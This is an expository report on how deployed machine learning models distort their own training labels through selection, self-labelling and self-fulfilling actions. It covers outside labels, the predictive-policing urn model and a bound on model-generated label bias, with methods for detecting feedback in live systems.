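# Using outside labels to break feedback loops in deployed machine learning systems

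## How a deployed model shapes its own labels, and what an outside label is

A deployed machine learning model is one whose predictions an organisation acts on, such as when a bank refuses a loan, a hospital orders a scan or a website moves a video to the top of the page. Most organisations also retrain such a model on recent data from time to time, because customers, diseases and criminals change. But the model's earlier outputs have already affected which cases anyone examined, what the records contain and sometimes what happened to the people concerned. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data later used to retrain or evaluate it. This can produce data that appear to confirm the model's errors. One remedy is to use outside labels, which are answers the organisation obtains independently of the model.

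### A payment-fraud model

An online marketplace might screen payments for fraud with a model that takes in features such as the amount, the delivery address and the age of the account, and returns a probability of fraud. The marketplace blocks payments above some threshold, say 50%, and lets the rest through. The ground truth is whether a payment was actually fraudulent, which the marketplace seldom observes directly. Instead it has a label, the recorded answer for the case. The label usually comes from a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank takes the money back. The marketplace then marks the payment as fraud. This label can differ from the ground truth, because a cardholder may miss a fraudulent payment by not reading the statement, or may dispute a genuine purchase.

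Chargebacks take weeks to arrive, and blocked payments never produce them. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training set from eBay with about 2.06 million approved payments, which have fraud labels, and 3.91 million blocked ones, which have none. The payments company Stripe also warns customers in its documentation that a merchant who wants to relax a blocking rule cannot know which of the blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

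The gap also limits how well the marketplace can check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of the payments it scores at 20% turn out to be fraud. The marketplace can check this for scores below the threshold, but it has no labels for scores above it. A score of 90% might correspond to a fraud rate of 90% or of 40%, and the marketplace could not find out which by retraining on chargebacks.

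### Three routes into the training data

Blocking is an example of selection, where the model's score determines which cases anyone checks. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores learns whether they repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Labels that exist only for cases that received a certain decision are called selective labels. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors choose for a definitive test have an established diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Selection can do harm even when the model changes nobody's behaviour. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) constructed a small example in which every case is actually positive, yet retraining only on accepted cases moves the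 model to one end of its permitted range, when full labels would move it to the other.

A model's output can also be recorded as the correct label. For example, software may fill in the topic of a complaint, and a clerk may press "confirm"; the next model then trains on that guess. Fraud teams do something similar when they store a blocked case as a confirmed fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues simulated this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), using more than 500,000 real applications for bank accounts. Over four monthly rounds, they trained new models on data in which every application flagged by an earlier model was labelled as fraud. Each time, they set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of legitimate applicants according to the recorded labels. According to the true labels, the share of legitimate older applicants who were flagged rose from about 8% to 30%.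 The rise did not show in the recorded labels, because legitimate applicants flagged by one model were counted as fraudsters when the team trained and checked the next. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Taori and Hashimoto formalised the equivalent loop in which developers scrape earlier models' outputs from the internet to train later ones.

Finally, the action that a prediction triggers can change the outcome. If a navigation app recommends a clear road, drivers take it and the road jams. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) calls such predictions self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes the opposite, a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, and the higher payments cause the default. In the fraud example, a high score might trigger an identity check that scares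 the thief off. No chargeback follows, so the next model trains on a record that makes such payments look harmless.

Hardt expresses the effect of action in a formula for the expected outcome of a case *x*, α*f*\*(*x*) + β*h*(*x*), where *f*\* is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, *h*(*x*) is the deployed model's prediction, and α and β are their weights. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of watching because the platform displays the video more prominently. If the model first predicts 10 minutes, people watch for 15. After it is retrained to predict 15, they watch for 17.5, and after it is retrained to predict 17.5, they watch for 18.75. The sequence settles at 20 minutes, where the prediction equals the observed watch time and both are double the stable signal.

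Agreement with observed outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model does any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital wants to cut back on radiotherapy for dying patients, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model now separates short from long survivors even more sharply than before. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that a model well calibrated on data from both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and is useless for deciding on treatment.

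### The classification by Pagan and colleagues

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by which part of the decision-making process a decision alters. The process begins with a person drawn from the population. Measured features and an observed outcome imperfectly reflect that person's real characteristics. The model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can feed back into this process at five points.

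| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward as a case | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
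| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer sees the skills only of people it hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Measurement |

Representation bias means that the data do not match the population. Historical bias means that the data match the population, but past unfair treatment has shaped the people in it. Measurement bias means that a recorded proxy is less accurate for some people than for others.

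Selection corresponds to the ML model loop, and action to the individual, feature and outcome loops. Recording outputs as answers has no category of its own, but it fits best under the ML model loop because it also changes the training set. Several loops can run at once, and lending can contain all five. Fybish and Susnjak adopt the classification in their review of 84 works.

To compare the loops, Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a single item, such as a video, to 1,000 users in two groups. Each user has a true interest in the item between 0 and 1, which in most runs averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. A logistic regression uses a user's past clicks to predict whether they will click, and the site recommends the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5. The site retrains the model after every round.

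The loops had different effects. When users without a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to join whichever group was larger, group 2 shrank from 504 people to 89 within 10,000 steps. When recommendations shifted people's interests, the two groups polarised. When only recommended users yielded labels, predictions for group 1 soon became accurate, while those for group 2 stayed poor for much longer. Group 2's predictions recovered only because noise lifted a few of its users over the threshold, which produced the missing labels. The feature loop helped, because the site at first understated group 2's interest by 0.2 and new clicks had removed the error after 50,000 steps.

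In the simulation, the outcome loop caused an error that could not be detected from the click records. The model started out unbiased and was retrained on clicks, but a recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by as much. After about 10,000 steps, the gap between prediction and true interest had settled at roughly 0.2 for group 1 and −0.2 for group 2. An average user in group 1 scored about 0.9 instead of 0.7, and one in group 2 about 0.1 instead of 0.3. The model still predicted clicks accurately, and the error had stopped growing, so an alarm triggered by change would not have gone off. The size of the error follows from the assumed 20% effect and should not be taken as an estimate for any real site, but the mechanism requires only that a site treat clicks as a measure of interest.

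### Three tests for an outside label

A label is an outside label if every case had a known, non-zero chance of receiving one, the model did not influence the recorded value, and the label measures what matters.

The chance that a case gets a label may vary, and may even depend on the model's score, provided that it is above zero and the operator knows it and can correct for it later. A marketplace that blocks every payment scored above 50% doesn't meet this requirement, because the blocked payments have no chance of getting a label. It would meet it by letting one in 1,000 of them through at random. Applied to the blocked payments in eBay's training set, that rate would have yielded about 3,900 labels where there were none. Manapat's 2015 *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* recommended injecting randomness into live decisions to obtain unbiased training data, with Stripe's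 fraud models as the example. Random audits, such as those of tax returns, meet the requirement directly, but medical evaluations often don't. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, identifies verification bias as their main limitation, because only seven checked a cancer registry for women who had screened negative.

A model's influence on the recorded value is harder to notice, since a person may have entered every label by hand. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people judged each of 200 excerpts. The majority verdict matched 40% of the themes picked by the language model GPT-4 when annotators worked unaided, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Using the aided labels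 as the answer key raised GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model was the same. The suggestions did not save time. These annotators were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts may resist the influence better, but professionals report it too. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a bank investigator says that knowing the model's risk rating "absolutely influences" the handling of an alert. A simple remedy, used in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), is for annotators to commit to a judgment before they see the model's.

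Hiding the score is not enough if the prediction has already triggered an action. A doctor who knows nothing about the model will correctly record a death, even if the model's advice to withhold treatment contributed to it. To get outside labels then, the organisation has to avoid acting on the prediction for a randomly chosen holdout group of cases.

The remaining test is whether the label records the right thing. A marketplace could let payments through at random and keep every score hidden, but if it uses chargebacks as its labels, it will still miss the thefts that nobody disputes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a more harmful mismatch. An American algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs used healthcare spending as its measure of need, and as a result fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Even a sound measure can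 be influenced by the model's output. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026), 33 of 34 studies used a reference standard likely to classify the condition correctly, but only 14 reported that its interpretation was blinded. Reviewers of diagnostic studies already judge such matters separately using tools like QUADAS-3 (University of Bristol, 2026), which has distinct headings for participants, the test under study, the target condition and the analysis.

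### Correlation with the model's outputs

Good outside labels correlate with a good model's outputs because both follow the truth. People sometimes describe such labels as "weakly correlated with the model's outputs", which is wrong if taken literally. Labels assigned by coin toss would have no correlation with the outputs, but they would be useless.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and that the model flags 90 of these along with 45 legitimate ones. A reviewer who never sees the flags judges each payment correctly 95% of the time. On average, this reviewer will call 65% of the flagged payments fraud and 6% of the unflagged ones. The reviewer's labels are strongly correlated with the model's flags only because both depend on whether a payment is fraudulent. Among the legitimate payments, the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the model flagged them, and the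 same is true among the fraudulent ones.

Suppose the reviewer now sees the flags and, influenced by them, labels 30% of the flagged legitimate payments as fraud instead of 5%. The share of flagged payments labeled as fraud rises from 65% to 73%, while the real share is still 67%. To prevent this, the label must not depend on the output once the truth is fixed. In symbols, *L* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *Y*, where *L* is the label, *Ŷ* is the output and *Y* is the truth.

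Where the model's actions change outcomes, *Y* must be the outcome that would have occurred without them. Otherwise the clicks in the recommender simulation would meet the condition, since the site records each click correctly. Hiding the model's score from reviewers is also not enough to meet the condition, because a forged document that misleads the model may mislead a reviewer in the same way. A call to the cardholder, who knows whether the purchase was genuine, does not depend on the document.

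## Why outside labels stop the drift

Outside labels restrain a feedback loop because they keep arriving in proportion to the true rates, however far the model has strayed from them. Researchers have analyzed this effect mathematically for two simple loops. In one, a police force sends patrols to the places where earlier patrols found crime. In the other, developers train a model partly on labels that earlier models produced. In both loops, a modest stream of outside labels prevents the worst outcome but usually leaves some error, the size of which can be calculated.

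### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and police forces use the forecasts to plan patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues distinguish reported incidents, which residents call in, from discovered incidents, which are recorded only because an officer was there. They use an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory, to study what happens when a force relies on discovered incidents alone.

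The urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour. The proportion of red balls is both the force's estimate of the red district's share of crime and the chance that the red district gets the next patrol. The model favours the police by assuming that the officer finds crime at the true rate in both districts and has no prejudice about where to look.

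Even so, the force can't discover that two districts have the same amount of crime. If the rates are equal, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every proportion is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues also use records from Oakland, California, where the two districts with the most past incidents had 609 and 379. An urn that started with those numbers would stay close to 62% red, the first district's share of those incidents, even if crime in the two districts were identical.

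If the districts' crime rates differ at all, one district eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the correct split would send 52.4% of patrols to the second district. To see why the force overshoots, consider a simplified version in which it starts with an even split and then plans each season's patrols solely from the previous season's discoveries. The first season's discoveries favour the second district by 11 to 10, which matches the crime rates. The force then patrols the two districts in that ratio, which multiplies the difference in crime rates, so the next season's discoveries favour the second district by 121 to 100. The ratio grows by 10% every season. After 10 seasons the second district gets 72% of the patrols, and after 50 it gets 99%.

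The proof concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach when the crime rates are close. In an urn that keeps every ball, the second district's records have to grow about 2,000-fold before the odds move from even to two to one. But police forces usually train on a recent window of data, and forgetting old records speeds up the drift. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. They used estimates of daily drug use in Oakland as crime rates, with 3.69 incidents in the busiest district and 2.82 in the next busiest. The busiest district's correct share of patrols is therefore 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%. Across 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, the simulations converged on sending every patrol to that district.

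### Adding residents' reports

Residents' reports reach the police no matter where the officer is that day. In the urn model they count as outside labels because residents are assumed to report crime at the same rate everywhere. Let *w* be the weight the force gives to a report, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to an incident the officer discovers. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the crime rates in the first and second districts, with λ₁ > λ₂, and let *x* be the share of patrols sent to the first district.

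On an average day, the first district adds (1 − *w*)*x*λ₁ to the records through discoveries and *w*λ₁ through reports. The second adds (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)λ₂ and *w*λ₂. The patrol share stops moving when the first district's share of the new records equals *x*. Rearranging that condition gives

(1 − *w*) *x*(1 − *x*)(λ₁ − λ₂) = *w*(λ₁ + λ₂)(*x* − *x*₀),

where *x*₀ = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) is the correct share. The left side is the push from discovered incidents, and the right side is the pull from reports, which grows as *x* moves away from the correct share. With no reports the right side is zero, so *x* has to be 0 or 1, and only 1 is stable. With reports, the left side is still positive as long as discoveries carry some weight and the crime rates differ. The right side must then be positive too, so *x* always exceeds *x*₀. Mixing in reports therefore reduces the error without removing it.

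The table applies this equation, from Ensign and colleagues, to three pairs of districts. The percentages were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper. The last column compares the busiest Oakland district, which had 609 past incidents, with one they picked at random, which had 7 but an estimated rate of 2.36 a day.

| Weight of reports | Rates 11% and 10% | Rates 3.69 and 2.82 | Rates 3.69 and 2.36 |
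|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 78% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 1 (correct share) | 52.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

(Anyone who checks these figures against the published formula should note that it has two roots. The printed one, with a minus sign, applies when the first district has less crime. When it has more, the plus sign gives the right answer.)

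A weight of 0.01 has about the same average effect as residents reporting one crime in 100, and it barely helps the Oakland districts. A weight of 0.1 removes about half of the excess for the first Oakland pair. Equal weights leave an error of 3 percentage points for that pair and 5 in the last column, where the crime rates are further apart. This is a problem for the police because predictive policing is only useful when crime rates differ, as Ensign and colleagues point out.

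### Dropping records in proportion to patrols

The force can remove the remaining error by correcting for how often it patrols each district. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either of two districts, but the first district gets 90 of every 100 patrols. Officers will discover about nine crimes in the first district and one in the second. If the force then discards each record from the first district with 90% probability and each record from the second with 10% probability, it keeps an average of 0.9 records from each, which reflects their equal crime rates.

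In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the two draws have different colours. The chance of adding a ball is then *x*λ₁(1 − *x*) for red and (1 − *x*)λ₂*x* for black. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the new balls arrive in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂ whatever the current patrol split. If the force also uses residents' reports, it should filter only the discovered incidents, because the reports don't depend on patrols.

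In the example, the filter discards more than 80% of the discoveries. The force could instead keep every record and use inverse-probability weighting, which makes records from rarely patrolled districts count for more. Neither method works if a district gets no patrols, because there are no records to keep or weight. Ensign and colleagues also warn that extending the filter to many districts may cause technical difficulties, because the chance of patrolling each one becomes small.

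They then tested the repair on PredPol, a commercial system that models crime like earthquakes. It gives each district a background rate and assumes that every incident temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Each day, the simulation trained the model on the previous 180 days of incidents and sent the officer to one of two districts, with probability proportional to each district's predicted rate. The researchers applied the repair by filtering PredPol's input, without changing the software. For instance, if PredPol predicted six incidents in one district and two in the other, they kept each incident discovered in the first district with probability 2/8 and each one discovered in the second with probability 6/8.

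In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unmodified system's patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not converge to the correct ones. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. PredPol also appeared susceptible to runaway feedback when the input included many reported incidents, until the researchers filtered the discovered ones. This is good evidence that the filter can work on software whose internals the operator cannot change, but the simulation assumed that crimes followed fixed rates and that officers discovered them without bias, and real police forces cannot count on either.

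In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 or 400 officers distributed across Baltimore's neighbourhoods for 300 days, using the city's crime records. Each officer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance. In four of the eight settings, the system learned only from detected crimes. In the other four, it also received a random 40% of all crimes as residents' reports.

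Patrols under PredPol became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, including those with reports. That agrees with the urn model's prediction that adding reports without correcting the discoveries is not enough to stop the drift. But when reported crime shifted to a neighbourhood that had seemed quiet, officers gradually followed it, and the measured bias fell for a while before rising again. With records of all crimes, PredPol's patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, whereas with records of aggravated assault they shifted towards Black ones. PredPol drifted faster than the simpler hot-spot maps it was compared with, but it was fairer and more accurate on average. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so the simulation cannot show how the system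 would perform with flawed reports.

### When a model labels its own training data

In the policing loop, the model affects where labels are collected but doesn't assign them. In the loop that Taori and Hashimoto formalised, the model's outputs become the labels. Suppose some people tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's suggestions. Each time developers collect photos from the internet, they add *m* labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model to their training pool, then retrain on the whole pool.

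The analysis follows a single statistic, such as the proportion of photos tagged as showing a woman. Let *b* be the pool's bias, the difference between this statistic in the pool and in purely human labels. Let *d* be the one-round error, the largest difference in this statistic between a newly trained model's outputs and its training data. If *d* is small, the training method has what the 2022 version of the paper calls "consistent calibration" and the version published in 2023 calls "uniform faithfulness". This property differs from ordinary calibration because a model that faithfully copies a badly biased dataset is consistently calibrated even though its predictions do not match the truth.

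Accurate models can have a large one-round error. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, two thirds of whom are nurses. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses, so it will be right 67% of the time but have a one-round error of 33 percentage points. If its outputs then make up half of the data, the proportion of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead labelled a random two thirds of the photos as nurses would leave the proportion unchanged, although only 56% of its labels would be correct.

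The bound on the bias follows from the point at which the pool stops changing. In the worst case every model errs in the same direction, so a model trained on a pool with bias *b* produces labels with bias *b* + *d*. Human labels have no bias by definition. The average bias of a new batch is therefore (*k*/(*m* + *k*))(*b* + *d*). The pool is stable when this equals the bias it already has:

*b* = (*k*/(*m* + *k*))(*b* + *d*).

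Solving for *b* gives *kd*/*m*. The model's own bias is *b* + *d*, which comes to

((*m* + *k*)/*m*) *d*.

The multiplier is one divided by the proportion of human labels in each batch. If the one-round error is 0.02, or 2 percentage points, the model's bias can't exceed 0.04 when half of the new labels come from people, or 0.20 when a tenth do. At 1%, the formula gives 2.0, which guarantees nothing because a proportion can't be wrong by more than 1. Without human labels, the formula gives no limit.

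The full proof shows that the bias never exceeds this level as the pool grows. If *n* is the size of the pool after a round, the new bias is at most (1 − *m*/*n*) times the old bias, plus *kd*/*n*. If the old bias is exactly *kd*/*m*, the first term reduces it by *kd*/*n* and the second adds the same amount back, so the bound stays at *kd*/*m*. The pool starts with no bias, so its bias can approach *kd*/*m* but not exceed it. The theorem assumes that the one-round error does not grow as the pool does.

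The bias can approach its limit slowly. In one of the experiments below, the pool started with 50,000 cases and grew by 5,000 a round, and the model labelled 80% of the additions. If the one-round error stayed constant, the recursion above implies that the bias would have covered only about 37% of the distance to its limit after 90 rounds. A bias that looks small in a short trial of five or ten retrainings may have had little time to build up.

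### Experiments with images, roles and text

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theorem in 2022 on three tasks. In the two image tasks, the model produced either 50% or 80% of each batch of new labels. The first task used small synthetic pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the proportion of pictures the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points with 50% model labels and by 0.8 points with 80%. Both rises were within the bound. Accuracy also rose, by 2.4 and 1.6 points, because the training set had grown tenfold, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the drift in both cases.

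The bound was loose here because the one-round error shrank as the data grew. To test the bound under harsher conditions, the researchers trained each new model on 50,000 cases drawn at random from the pool, which kept the error roughly constant. The bias then rose further and came closer to the bound. To explain why the error is generally small, they cite a 2020 conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal that classifiers which fit their training data almost perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions of labels within broad groups of similar cases, much as random sampling would.

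Labelling people's roles in photos went much worse. In activities where women made up about 70% of the human labels, the first model already tagged 90% of the people as women, a one-round error of 20 percentage points before any feedback. With half human labels, the theorem's bound is 40 points, which would take the proportion past 100%, so it sets no useful limit here. After 16 rounds the model tagged 95% as women when people supplied half of the new labels, and 97% when they supplied a fifth. In activities where women were a minority, averaging 31%, the proportion tagged as women fell below 10%. Supplying more human labels made little difference because the training method exaggerated whatever imbalance it was given.

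For text, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to complete sentences, with 80% of the new training text coming from the model. They compared text produced by nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the likelier candidates, with text produced by beam search, which looks for the single most probable continuation. Beam search often filled its output with quotation marks, so they measured repetition by counting them. Human completions contained 0.1 quotation marks on average. Over 13 rounds the count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

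After 13 rounds, the beam-search result exceeded the theorem's limit. This does not refute the theorem, because beam search is not guaranteed to have a small or shrinking one-round error. Repetition grew strongly even when only 5% of the new text came from the model. At that mix, the formula limits bias to about 5% more than the one-round error, so the error itself probably grew as training continued, which the theorem assumes does not happen. If bias rises despite plentiful human labels, an operator should therefore check the training and output methods before attributing the rise to the feedback loop.

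With beam search, feedback made the models' completions less toxic, a change most developers would welcome even though it moved the models further from the human data. An automatic classifier labeled about 23% of the human completions toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' completions. After feedback, the rate was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search.

As a remedy, Taori and Hashimoto overfitted the beam-search model, training it until it nearly memorised its data and so matched the data's proportions more closely. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the share of five-token sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 32 to 599. The experiment supports the theory, but few developers would accept a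 model so damaged.

### Where the assumptions fail

Taori and Hashimoto's bound holds only if the cases come from the same source in every round and the model influences only their labels. This is plausible for holiday photos, but not for recommender systems or predictive policing, where the model also determines which cases appear. The urn model covers that kind of selection, but only for counts of incidents in two places. A system that both selects cases and labels them needs protection against both kinds of feedback, and neither formula gives its total error.

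The bound also applies to an average, which can hide errors on rare cases. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a learner that always chooses the rule with the fewest errors on its training data. If one type of case has a 1 in *n* chance of appearing, a first dataset of *n* examples will miss it about 37% of the time. The learner then has to guess, and its guess enters later datasets as a label. If the guess was wrong, the learner will repeat it until correct human labels for that type outnumber the wrong ones from models.

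Each wrong label makes an error harder to correct, and each human label makes it easier. Suppose people supply 10% of the labels for the rare type, and wrong labels outnumber correct ones by one. By a standard calculation for random walks, the error has an 8 in 9 chance of becoming permanent. If people supply at least half of the labels for that type, the error is certain to be corrected eventually. A large overall share of human labels does not help if few of them fall on the cases the model gets wrong.

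The formulas also don't allow for biased outside labels. PredPol has said that it does not use arrests or drug offences, which would put it close to the bottom row of the table above, where the loop disappears. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined what can still go wrong by simulating six years of crime in Bogotá. They used a survey in which the proportion of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% between districts. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes, and each day it chose 50 one-square-kilometre areas as hot spots. The simulation used no patrol data, so there was no feedback.

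The error was still large. The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims but the lowest rate of reporting, and the model placed only 20.4% of the correct number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where reporting was more common, it placed 126.1%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar distortions, so the problem did not depend on the earthquake-style model.

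Akpinar and colleagues divided the predictions by each district's reporting rate. The method brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the true number, but it often picked the wrong squares because the survey could not show how reporting varied within a district. In the urn model, differences in reporting between districts lead to a stable but incorrect result. If two districts have equal crime and residents report 13% of it in one and 28% in the other, a force that relies entirely on reports will send 32% of its patrols to the first. Collecting more of these reports would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the correct 50%.

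Finally, both formulas assume that the true crime rate stays the same, but patrols may change it. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, and another in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction. If patrols do deter crime, even complete and accurate reports from a patrolled district will understate how much crime there would be without the patrols. To estimate the difference, the force would need a holdout group of times or places without extra patrols.

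The truth can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new product or a new type of fraud. A large pool then slows the correction by as much as it slowed the build-up of bias. If a pool of 500,000 cases gains 2,500 human labels a round, those labels close only about 0.5% of the gap between the old truth and the new one each round. If the human share of new labels also falls from 50% to 10% as a tool becomes popular, the limit on accumulated bias rises from two to ten times the one-round error.

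Recent work has begun to study loops with other structures. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers two models in a joint loop, and one of its main results assumes that the share of real data exceeds a threshold for each model. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) includes experiments with a loop that overwrites labels instead of adding new ones. After every pass through the training images, it relabels the 7.5% the classifier is least certain about with the classifier's own answers. The bound does not cover such a loop, because it assumes that human labels stay in the pool. An organisation that lets a model "clean" its old records may be deleting the outside labels that protect it from drift.

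## Testing a live system for feedback

An organisation can often find out whether its model affects its own data before it pays for outside labels, but an ordinary monitoring dashboard is unsuitable for this. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside a hospital's medical records system, includes a typical dashboard. It pairs each prediction with the label that later appears in the records, calculates the model's performance and tracks averages of the features, labels and predictions. If the model has influenced the labels, the test data contain the same errors as the training data, so the dashboard counts wrong predictions as correct.

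*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes models that get worse with retraining while their performance on the recorded labels seems stable or even improves. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal this problem because nobody acts on the predictions. Missing labels also distort performance estimates. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated three models meant to spare patients unnecessary blood tests. Once doctors skip the tests a model predicts are unnecessary, its measured performance on the remaining results can differ from its performance on all patients.

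Automatic drift detectors have a related weakness. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two common detectors on simulated feedback loops. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate increases, missed the loops in every setting, because a self-fulfilling loop can reduce the recorded errors. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the data, caught all but the weakest loops when the model was driving the change. But it would also raise an alarm for a new season or a new type of customer. To distinguish the model's influence from other causes, the operator has to deliberately change some predictions and observe the effects.

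### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a result is news. The model has learned that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features a result because it scored highly, the extra clicks raise its next score. If engineers knew every way the scores fed back into the model, they could switch each one off and measure the difference, but in a large company they may not know who uses the scores. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example in which an advertising team starts using another team's estimate of whether a search has commercial intent. The advertising team fetches more ads for searches rated as commercial, which raises the price of a click, and the model treats expensive clicks as evidence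 of commercial intent.

Wager and colleagues test for such a loop by adding a small random number to each prediction before anyone else can use it. The number is unrelated to the site, the season or the news, so if it correlates with tomorrow's prediction more than chance would produce, the published prediction must have affected something that tomorrow's prediction depends on. A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions would not reveal a loop, because a news site is about news on both days and its predictions would correlate anyway.

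Let *ŷ*ₜ be today's prediction and νₜ the noise, so that the system publishes *ŷ*ₜ + νₜ. In the simplest case, feedback adds β times the published score to the next prediction. A linear regression of tomorrow's predictions on today's noise then estimates β as

β̂ = Cov(*ŷ*ₜ₊₁, νₜ) / Var(νₜ).

With *n* independent cases, the standard error of this estimate is about σ / (σ_ν√*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions and σ_ν is that of the noise. Suppose that σ is 1, σ_ν is 0.1 and the model scores 100,000 search results. The standard error is then about 0.03, so a slope of 0.1 would be about three standard errors from zero. With half as much noise, the team would need four times as many results for the same precision. The team can also gain precision by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's prediction explains. If what remains has half the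 standard deviation, the standard error also halves.

Feedback is not always proportional to the score and may jump at the threshold where a decision changes. Wager and colleagues therefore fit one flexible curve for how tomorrow's prediction normally depends on today's, then use the noise to fit a second curve for the feedback. The noise reveals only how feedback differs between scores, so the test cannot detect feedback that adds the same amount to every prediction.

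The pilot used a classifier from a working search engine, which the company was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The researchers took about 100,000 records from the site's logs rather than adding noise to the live site. They used half the records to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. Half a dozen rules created the feedback. One, for instance, raised a feature that was already high if the published score was above 50%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*. One standard deviation moves a score of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points and a score of 5% by about 0.5.

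The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although the rules violated its assumption that feedback depends only on the published score. The average feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so the test could detect a loop before it did much damage. In six further simulations with larger noise, including one with no feedback, the fitted curves matched the true ones.

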